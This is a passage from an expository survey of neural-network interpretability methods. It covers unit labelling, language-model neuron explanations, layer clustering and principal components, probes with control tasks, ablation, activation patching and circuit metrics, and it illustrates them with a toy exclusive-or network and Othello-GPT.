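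In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked human raters to check the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They included only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units qualified, and raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden had few words for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something absent from Broden can't get a correct label.

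They also tested whether single units were special by rotating the layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, as expected if the layer has a privileged basis. Since the next layer can reverse the rotation, good predictions don't require units to match concepts.

The task a network was trained on affected which detectors it contained. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a place involves many objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Units and concepts never matched one to one. According to *Learned Features*, 91 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of one version of VGG-16 were dog detectors, and 193 matched no concept.

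### Removing units and forcing them on

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the labels in Broden with those of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel automatically and covered 1,825 concepts. They also changed the threshold to the top 1% of activations. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

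Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". On pictures from another dataset, a threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence of the match than the unit's IoU of 0.09, partly because it doesn't depend on the segmentation network, whose average IoU with human labels was only 23.4% for objects.

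In the same network, the snow unit mattered for the class "ski resort". Removing that unit and the three others that mattered most, which matched mountains, houses and trees, lowered balanced accuracy on the class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left, the network still reached 77.7% on ski resorts but was almost useless for everything else. The researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels, so the result shows that the class depends on few units but does not by itself show that the labels are right.

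*GAN Dissection* (2018) used unit labels to choose which units to remove or activate in generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into pictures. In a network that drew churches, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Forcing 20 door units to be active added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. In a network that drew conference rooms, removing the units for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them, so other units may also contribute.

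### Descriptions written by a language model

Network dissection can only choose labels from a fixed list. Steven Bills and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, had a language model write the descriptions instead. Their method, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, starts with text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron. GPT-4 receives these excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation. In a separate step, a language model receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the actual ones a:

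r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

where s̄ and ā are the averages. A perfect explanation would score 1, and a useless one about 0. Correlation ignores the scale of the activations.

They did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most explanations scored poorly. A low score may mean that the neuron has no simple description, or that GPT-4 failed to find one.

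An explanation can also score well despite large errors. Suppose a model explains h₁ in the counting network as "active when both inputs are on". For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), this explanation predicts 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the actual activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The correlation is 0.82, even though the explanation misses two of the three inputs that activate the unit.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in the GPT-2 XL explanations. They treated each explanation as a claim about which text activates the neuron, and tested that claim on new text. An explanation can fail because the neuron stays inactive on text that fits the explanation, or because it responds to text that doesn't. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons,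 they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations suggested.

### Testing a description before accepting it

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, make a test on new inputs part of their method, SIEVE, which describes units in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers. SIEVE first selects units with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. For each selected unit, it takes the 20 pictures that activate the unit most, crops them to the region with the strongest response, and groups similar crops. CLIP then picks, from a fixed list, the two concepts that best fit each group.

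To verify a concept, an image generator draws new pictures of it. The activation rate is the share of these n pictures that push the unit above T, the threshold for the top 1% of its activations on ordinary pictures:

activation rate = (1/n) Σ 1[a(xᵢ) > T]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For one unit in ResNet-18, CLIP produced two candidate descriptions, small round whiskers and a curly, dense coat. The activation rate was 0.26 for the whiskers and 0.98 for the coat, which is evidence for the coat and against the whiskers.

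For ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had a mean activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But SIEVE discards concepts with below-average activation rates before computing the final mean, which necessarily raises it. Without this filter the mean is 73%, so the filter accounts for nearly half of the gain. Leaving out units that are hard to describe may account for some of the rest.

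The result also depends on the image generator. The rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which generators draw less faithfully, and 84% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes. The test covers only one of the two errors that Jing Huang and colleagues looked for. It can reject a concept that fails to excite the unit, but it can't reveal other things that excite the unit equally well, so the explanation "both inputs are on" for h₁ would pass.

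### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, notes that a neuron's response to a concept varies with the rest of the prompt. Its average response therefore depends on the set of prompts chosen. The method specifies that set in advance and measures how much the result changes when a program draws new prompts from it.

The test case is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code with 147,456 MLP neurons, and the concepts are elements of the programming language Python. For the "for" loop, a program generates three sets of prompts:

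- Set A contains "for" loops. The program draws the variable names, the nesting and the surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files.
- Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a piece of quoted text. It serves as a control for responses to the word alone.
- Set C contains ordinary code, whether or not it includes a loop. It supplies each neuron's usual mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ at similar positions in a prompt.

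The program rescales every activation a to z = (a − μ₀)/σ₀. A neuron's entry in the profile is its mean z over set A minus its mean z over set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's mean activation is higher for the loop (set A) than for the word alone (set B) by twice its usual spread, σ₀.

To find the noise in a profile, the program draws sets A and B twice and computes a profile from each draw. If cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles, the noise unit is

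d = √(2(1 − cos))

The median cosine was 0.986, which gives d ≈ 0.17. Wilam then expresses the distance between any two profiles as a multiple of d. Wilam runs nine checks before using the profiles, and two of them must pass before the method can be used. Shuffling the labels A and B, or comparing two halves of the same set, must produce a much weaker profile than the real comparison. For each of the 31 Python elements Wilam tested this way, the real profile was at least about six times as strong as nearly all of these artificial ones.

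In a baseline model with the same design but random weights, the profiles from the two draws already agree with a cosine of about 0.71, so agreement between repeated measurements comes partly from the prompts and the network's design. The untrained and trained models differ more clearly in the 5% of neurons with the largest entries, which Wilam calls carriers. The carrier sets from the two draws overlap by 28% in the untrained model and by 84% at the first saved stage of training.

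The neurons that carry the "for" loop overlap by only about a quarter with those that carry the same word in a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python. The overlap would be 5% by chance, and it is 87% between two samples for the loop. The neurons therefore don't simply respond to the word "for".

Wilam also tested whether the carriers matter by setting them to zero and measuring how well the model predicted tokens that Python's grammar fixes. At the end of the main training run, zeroing the carriers hurt prediction more than zeroing random sets of the same size for 14 of 16 elements. The median difference was 0.40 nats, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. For 8 of the 16 elements, zeroing the carriers hurt prediction more than zeroing any of 320 random sets.

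The profiles depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Changing the proportions of names, nesting and other details moved a profile by a median of 2.3 noise units. Both draws use the same eight basic forms of each Python element, which makes the noise unit too small for some purposes, so Wilam computes error ranges by resampling these forms. For eight compound statements, including "for", sets A and B also differ in the surrounding code, which affects their profiles. All results come from one model and one programming language, with mostly short prompts. The method covers only concepts listed beforehand, so a neuron outside every carrier set may respond to something absent from the prompts.

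## What information does a whole layer hold?

A layer can spread one piece of information over many units, in which case describing any single unit won't reveal it. So researchers also study all the units of a layer together. They treat the activations as coordinates, so a layer of 80 units turns each input into a point in an 80-dimensional space. They can then measure which inputs lie close together, in which directions the points spread out, and what a simple classifier can predict from them.

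### Clustering the patterns in NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, analysed a hidden layer in this way. Their feed-forward network, NETtalk, converted English spelling into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It took in seven letters at a time and gave the phoneme for the middle one. The other six supplied context, since a letter can have several sounds, as "a" does in "gave" and "have". The network had 203 input units (29 for each of the seven positions), 80 sigmoid hidden units and 26 output units. Of the output units, 21 coded features of the sound, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes it, and five coded stress and syllable boundaries.

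With no hidden layer, the network got 82% of the phonemes right on the 1,000 most common English words. The version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had reached 95%. About a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once.

To study the whole layer, they listed the 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as "p" pronounced as in "pet". For each correspondence, they averaged the activation of every hidden unit, which gave 79 points with 80 coordinates each. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. They measured the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. The order of the merges forms a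 tree.

Vowels and consonants fell into two separate branches. The vowels then grouped mainly by letter, so the different sounds of "a" tended to sit together. Consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. The split between vowels and consonants is partly built into the targets, because the output code describes vowels by features such as height and consonants by features such as "stop" or "nasal", but this doesn't explain why the vowels grouped by letter.

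Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the clustering trees were the same apart from some details. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change the distances between its points, so clustering avoids one of the ambiguities that affect single units. Jeffrey Elman later clustered the hidden activations of a recurrent network in the same way.

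The distance between hidden points can still be a poor guide to what the output depends on. In the counting network for exclusive-or, the hidden points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, (1, 0) and (2, 1) are 1.41 apart, and (0, 0) and (2, 1) are 2.24 apart. Clustering therefore merges (0, 0) with (1, 0), although the network outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

### Four pictures of a reading network

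In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, John Bullinaria (1994) found the same kind of error when comparing several methods on a larger network, a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units and two groups of output units, each with one unit per phoneme. The network correctly pronounced all 2,998 of its training words, including exceptions such as "give" and "pint", and 98.8% of a set of invented words. Because it pronounced "give" correctly, a picture of the hidden layer that puts "give" among words with a long "i" has lost information that the output layer uses.

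Clustering the averages for whole letter-to-sound correspondences produced sensible groups of vowels, consonants and silent letters. But clustering individual words put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", and placed words such as "find" and "kind" with the short "i" sounds. The tree reflected the usual spelling rules but missed the exceptions, even though the network had learned those too. The distances between words were all rather similar, with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so there was little cluster structure to find.

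Principal component analysis finds directions instead of groups. It subtracts each unit's average activation, then finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the units' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is that component's share of the variance. Plotting the first two components gives the two-dimensional projection that preserves the most variance.

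In Bullinaria's network, the first three components held just 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a flat picture left out most of it. Low variance doesn't mean low importance either. The four exclusive-or inputs give these positions along the two components of the counting network's hidden layer, measured from the point (0, 0):

| inputs | (h₁, h₂) | first component | second component | output |
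|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.23 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first component accounts for 93% of the variance and orders the inputs by how many ones they contain, but no single cut-off on it separates output 1 from output 0. The second component accounts for 7% of the variance, and a cut-off at 0.3 on it gives the correct output for every input. Someone who kept only the first component would conclude that the network counts ones and would miss the function it was trained to compute.

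Multidimensional scaling also places the points on a plane, adjusting their positions until the rank order of the distances between them is as close as possible to the order in the full space. For the averages of 65 letter-to-sound correspondences, the rank correlation with the original distances was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. Exception words were still in the wrong clusters, though they tended to be near the edge. With more words, the fit got worse, and words that were close together in the full space could appear far apart on the plane.

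None of these methods takes into account the weights from the hidden units to the output. Bullinaria therefore used these weights as directions. For phoneme p, each word's position is

sₚ = Σᵢ wₚᵢhᵢ + bₚ

which is the output unit's total before the sigmoid. A plot of this total for short "i" against the total for long "i" put every word on the correct side. The words nearest the border included "pint", "hive" and "wind", which have either an irregular vowel, similarly spelled words with another vowel, or two pronunciations. In the exclusive-or network the output weights are (1, −2), and the position along that direction is the output itself.

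Interpreting a layer through its output weights misses any information the output doesn't use. In the exclusive-or network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same position along (1, −2), so that position doesn't show whether the input contains no ones or two. The method also requires output units with known meanings that are connected directly to the layer, and a layer in the middle of a deep network has none.

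### Probes

For such a layer, researchers can choose a property and train a probe to predict it from the activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on inputs with known labels, such as words with their parts of speech, and record the layer's activations h.
2. Set some of the examples aside for testing.
3. Train the probe on the remaining examples to predict the label from h, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
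4. Count the share of test examples for which the probe predicts the right label. This is its accuracy.

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations h. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) write this probe as softmax(Ah + b), where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer, as in softmax(W₂ relu(W₁h)).

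A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 90% of the words in a test were nouns, a probe that always output "noun" would score 90%. Success also means different things for linear and nonlinear probes. If a linear probe succeeds, a single unit in the next layer could extract the property with one weighted sum. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but the network would need further computation to use it.

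No linear probe can read exclusive-or from the raw inputs, for the same reason that no linear model can compute it. The hidden layer of the counting network makes it readable by a linear probe. The score h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is 0.5 at the hidden point (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 0) and (2, 1), so it is positive only when exclusive-or is true.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A nonlinear probe with two relu units would also score 100% on the raw inputs, because it could learn the same weights as the counting network. The probe itself would then compute the exclusive-or. Hewitt and Liang make the general objection that as long as the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them. High accuracy may therefore reflect the probe's own learning.

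Linear probes have a milder version of the problem. A straight line can divide three points into two groups in any way, provided the points don't all lie on one line. A linear probe on the counting network's hidden points can therefore detect "both inputs are on" or "at least one input is on" just as well as exclusive-or. More dimensions make this easier, since a hyperplane in a 300-dimensional space can usually divide 301 points in any way.

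Bullinaria ran into this problem 25 years before Hewitt and Liang. He used discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two given groups, to tell long from short "i" sounds in his 300 hidden units. It separated 160 words perfectly, but it did so equally well when he assigned the words to groups at random. With far more examples and some further adjustment, he found a direction that classified 14,766 words and invented words correctly, but its borderline cases bore little relation to the network's. In a longer account, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, he measured an angle of 63° between this direction and the one given by the output weights. In a network with only 30 hidden units the angle was 3°, so the spare units had caused the mismatch.

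Hewitt and Liang turned the comparison with random labels into a standard test, the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a unit.)

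They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTM layers. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags may come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real tags only to 97.2%. Dropout, a common method of limiting a probe by switching off random units during training, didn't help with this task.

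Another safeguard is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo's learned word vectors but passed them through LSTM layers with random weights. The results for a linear probe were:

| source of activations | real tags | random tags | selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

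A probe predicts parts of speech only slightly more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from a layer with random weights. But the probe's lower score on random tags shows that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so it must rely more on other information to predict parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is slightly higher because words are easier to identify from it, not because it represents grammar better.

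Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. Pure memorisation is the best solution to the control task, so the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its method prompts the language model itself for the labels, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

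Description-length measures assess how easily a probe learns a property, instead of its final accuracy. A sender transmits the labels one at a time to a receiver who already has the activations. Before each label, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. If the probe gives the correct next label probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99. The total stays low if the layer represents the property plainly, because the probe then learns it from few examples. It is higher if the probe has to memorise individual words, even if its final accuracy is the same. The total also depends on the type of probe.

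Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags in African languages. But random word labels only test whether a probe has memorised words, and it may use other shortcuts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to one of these. It studies hidden states from the chains of thought of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Copying one of these states into another run sometimes recovers the right answer, and the paper tests whether probes can predict from the state if this will happen. Copying states from early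 in the chain works more often, so a probe could do well merely by detecting where in the chain a state came from.

One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Position alone therefore can't explain their scores, but the controls can't rule out a shortcut that varies among states at the same position.

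### Simple features can drown out complex ones

A layer can contain two equally important pieces of information, one of which stands out far more than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small feed-forward networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. They trained one output to give the value of a single input, which they call the easy feature, and another to give the parity of four other inputs, the hard feature. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new examples.

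The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, which both outputs read directly. For each feature, they used its value alone to predict the layer's activations as well as a linear formula could. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the actual list of activations, ĥ the prediction and h̄ the average. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. The counting network has a similar imbalance. The number of ones explains 91% of the variance in its hidden layer, and exclusive-or the other 9%.

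This misleads anyone who relies on principal components. In a plot of the first two, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature, parity, stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The weak parity signal still mattered, since shifting the activations along its direction flipped the parity output without affecting the output for the easy feature.

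The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute parity in several ways. Exclusive-or, for instance, can be built from "at least one is on" and "not both are on", or from "only the first is on" and "only the second is on". The difference network uses the second method. A network that mixes such methods spreads its computation of the hard feature over many patterns, and the final answer accounts for little of the variance in any of them. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

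Similarity measures can also mislead, including representational similarity analysis, the comparison of similarity tables that Theiss and colleagues studied. If each table lists the distances between hidden points for the four exclusive-or inputs, the tables for the counting and difference networks have a correlation of −0.89, although both networks compute exclusive-or. The table for a layer with a single unit that just counts the ones has a correlation of 0.97 with the counting network's table, even though no linear probe could read exclusive-or from that layer.

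Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Two networks that each computed two parities looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave much the same result as ordinary distance. Agreement between networks, like the matching trees in the three versions of NETtalk, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separate systems may agree mainly on the easiest features. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that learning pushes systems toward the same efficient solutions.

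The bias doesn't always favour simple features. In one set of experiments, ResNets, a type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With moderate dropout and the Adam training algorithm, fully trained networks even slightly favoured the hard feature. Frequency also matters. A feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output tended to explain more.

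A linear probe for parity would find it in the last hidden layer, because the output unit already computes it from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. But someone has to think of testing for parity first. Lampinen and colleagues worry that researchers will concentrate on features with strong signals and overlook others that matter just as much to behaviour. Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. An ordinary probe would find nothing, even though every intermediate result is there in full. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend to represent things more plainly.

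## Does the network use the information found in it?

A successful probe shows only that a layer's activations are correlated with a property. The output may not depend on that property, just as the difference network's output doesn't depend on which of the two inputs is on. A unit's selectivity is also only a correlation. To find out what a network uses, researchers change some of its activations during a run, which they call an intervention, and look at the effect on the output.

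### Ablation

Ablation fixes a unit's activation at a value that doesn't depend on the input, while the rest of the network runs as usual. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a set of inputs. The effect on an input x is

s(x) = M(x) − M(x, with h replaced by c)

where c is the replacement value and M is any number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the output itself or the probability of the right answer.

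In the counting network, where y = h₁ − 2h₂, h₂ has activations 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four inputs, so its mean activation is 0.25.

| inputs | normal output | output with h₂ = 0 | output with h₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting h₂ to 0 makes only the output for (1, 1) wrong, so h₂ seems to matter for that input alone. Setting it to its mean instead makes all four outputs wrong by at least 0.5. How important h₂ appears therefore depends on the replacement value. It also depends on the measure of damage, because mean ablation makes more outputs wrong but has a lower mean squared error (0.75) than zero ablation (1).

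Setting h₂ to zero does no harm on the first three inputs because zero is its normal value there, while h₂ is never 0.25 on any input. Something similar may explain a result in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. For a unit whose activation is usually around 5, though, zero would be the unusual value.

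### Activation patching

Instead of a constant, activation patching uses the activation that the network had on another input. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activation.
2. Run it on a target input, but put the recorded activation in place of the new one.
3. Compare the output with those of the two unmodified runs.

The two inputs usually differ in a single respect. One benchmark, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used to study grammar, pairs "The parents" with "The parent". A language model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". The measure M is the logit difference, where a logit is a token's score before softmax. Here it is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Researchers often rescale the result:

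recovery = (M(patched) − M(target)) / (M(source) − M(target))

A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to the source's. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1. Suppose we patch h₂ from a run on (1, 1), where the output is 0, into a run on (0, 1), where the output is 1. The hidden activations become (1, 1) and the output becomes −1, so the recovery is 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns about values outside the range from 0 to 1, and about pairs for which the denominator is close to zero.

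### Removing a direction

Information may lie along a direction and not in one unit. If v is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

removes it, because every h′ has the same position along v, namely zero. In the counting network, removing the direction (1, −2), scaled to length 1, makes the output 0 for every input. Fixing the position at its average instead gives 0.5 for every input, as in the best linear model. Removing the direction (2, 1) changes no output at all, even though it accounts for 93% of the variance in the hidden layer. A probe could use that direction to tell (0, 0) from (1, 1), but the output unit does not.

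### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers also test larger claims, for example that a certain set of units is responsible for a behaviour. Such a set, with the connections between its members, is a circuit. Let m(C) be the average of the measure M when only the circuit C works normally and mean ablation fixes everything else. Let m(C̄) be the average when the circuit itself is ablated and the rest works, m(∅) the average when everything is ablated, and m(full) that of the intact network. Arora and colleagues define

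faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the whole task alone, and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the network can't perform any of the task without it. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on 300 sentence pairs for each of four kinds of sentence. Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both measures when tested on 40 other pairs of each kind.

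Because both measures are averages, they can hide errors. For exclusive-or, let M be the distance by which the output lies on the correct side of 0.5, negative if it lies on the wrong side. The intact counting network averages 0.5. With both units at their means, the output is always 0.5, so the average is 0. If the circuit is h₂ alone and h₁ is fixed at its mean of 1, the outputs for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1, 1, 1 and −1, which gives distances of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 0.5, so faithfulness is 1. With h₁ working and h₂ at its mean, the average is 0, so completeness is 0. By both measures h₂ is a perfect circuit for exclusive-or, yet it gives the wrong answer for (0, 0), an error that the unnecessarily large margin on (1, 1) offsets in the average.

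### Are selective units more important?

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance completely. Add a copy of h₂ to the counting network, call it h₃, give it its own outgoing weight of −2 and pass the output through relu:

y = relu(h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃)

This network still computes exclusive-or. For (1, 1), the total before relu is −2, so the output is 0. Setting one copy to zero raises the total to 0, which leaves the output at 0. Ablating either copy alone doesn't change the output for any input, but setting both to zero raises the output for (1, 1) to 2. Someone who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to detect "both inputs are on".

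Redundancy complicates a well-known finding that more selective units are no more important to a network than others. Morcos and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They set units to zero one at a time (in the convolutional networks, whole activation maps) and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity for a class. For the digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less, and this was mainly due to the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units were also no more important than the others. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with a measure of how much information a unit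 carries about all the classes. They warned that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that excite them most, may be misleading.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing one unit often sharply reduces accuracy on a few classes, but accuracy on other classes can rise and hide the loss. The unit's selectivity predicts this loss reasonably well. In a scene classifier, removing the units most important for recognizing ski resorts had the same uneven effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that another follow-up removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial.

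Ablation can't answer a further question, which is whether a network needs to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened on training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. Discouraging selectivity raised ResNet18's test accuracy by more than 2% on a reduced version of ImageNet. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could be reduced by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and almost to zero with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further test showed that discouraging selectivity had mostly removed it, rather than moving it from single units to other directions.

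Although these networks can evidently classify pictures without class-selective units, an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Timing may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data. All these experiments measured selectivity for whole classes, such as "dog", so they provide little evidence about units that respond to fur or curved edges.

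### Othello-GPT

In one much-studied case, probes and interventions give consistent results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. Players take turns to place a black or white disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of square names such as "E3", without being given the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, which shows that the network hadn't just memorised games.

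The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, little better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, they picked a square and changed the activations x until the probe reported a different disc there:

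x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the mismatch between the probe's report and the altered board, and α is the step size. They then compared the N legal next moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both missing and wrong moves. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the unedited network. For boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. A network that had only memorised correlations between moves would be unlikely to predict the right moves for these unreachable boards.

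Linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6% at the best layers. Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whether the move is odd. A linear probe may be able to predict each of these but not their exclusive-or.

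The linear code also simplified the intervention. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486, a less complete effect than that of the other interventions.

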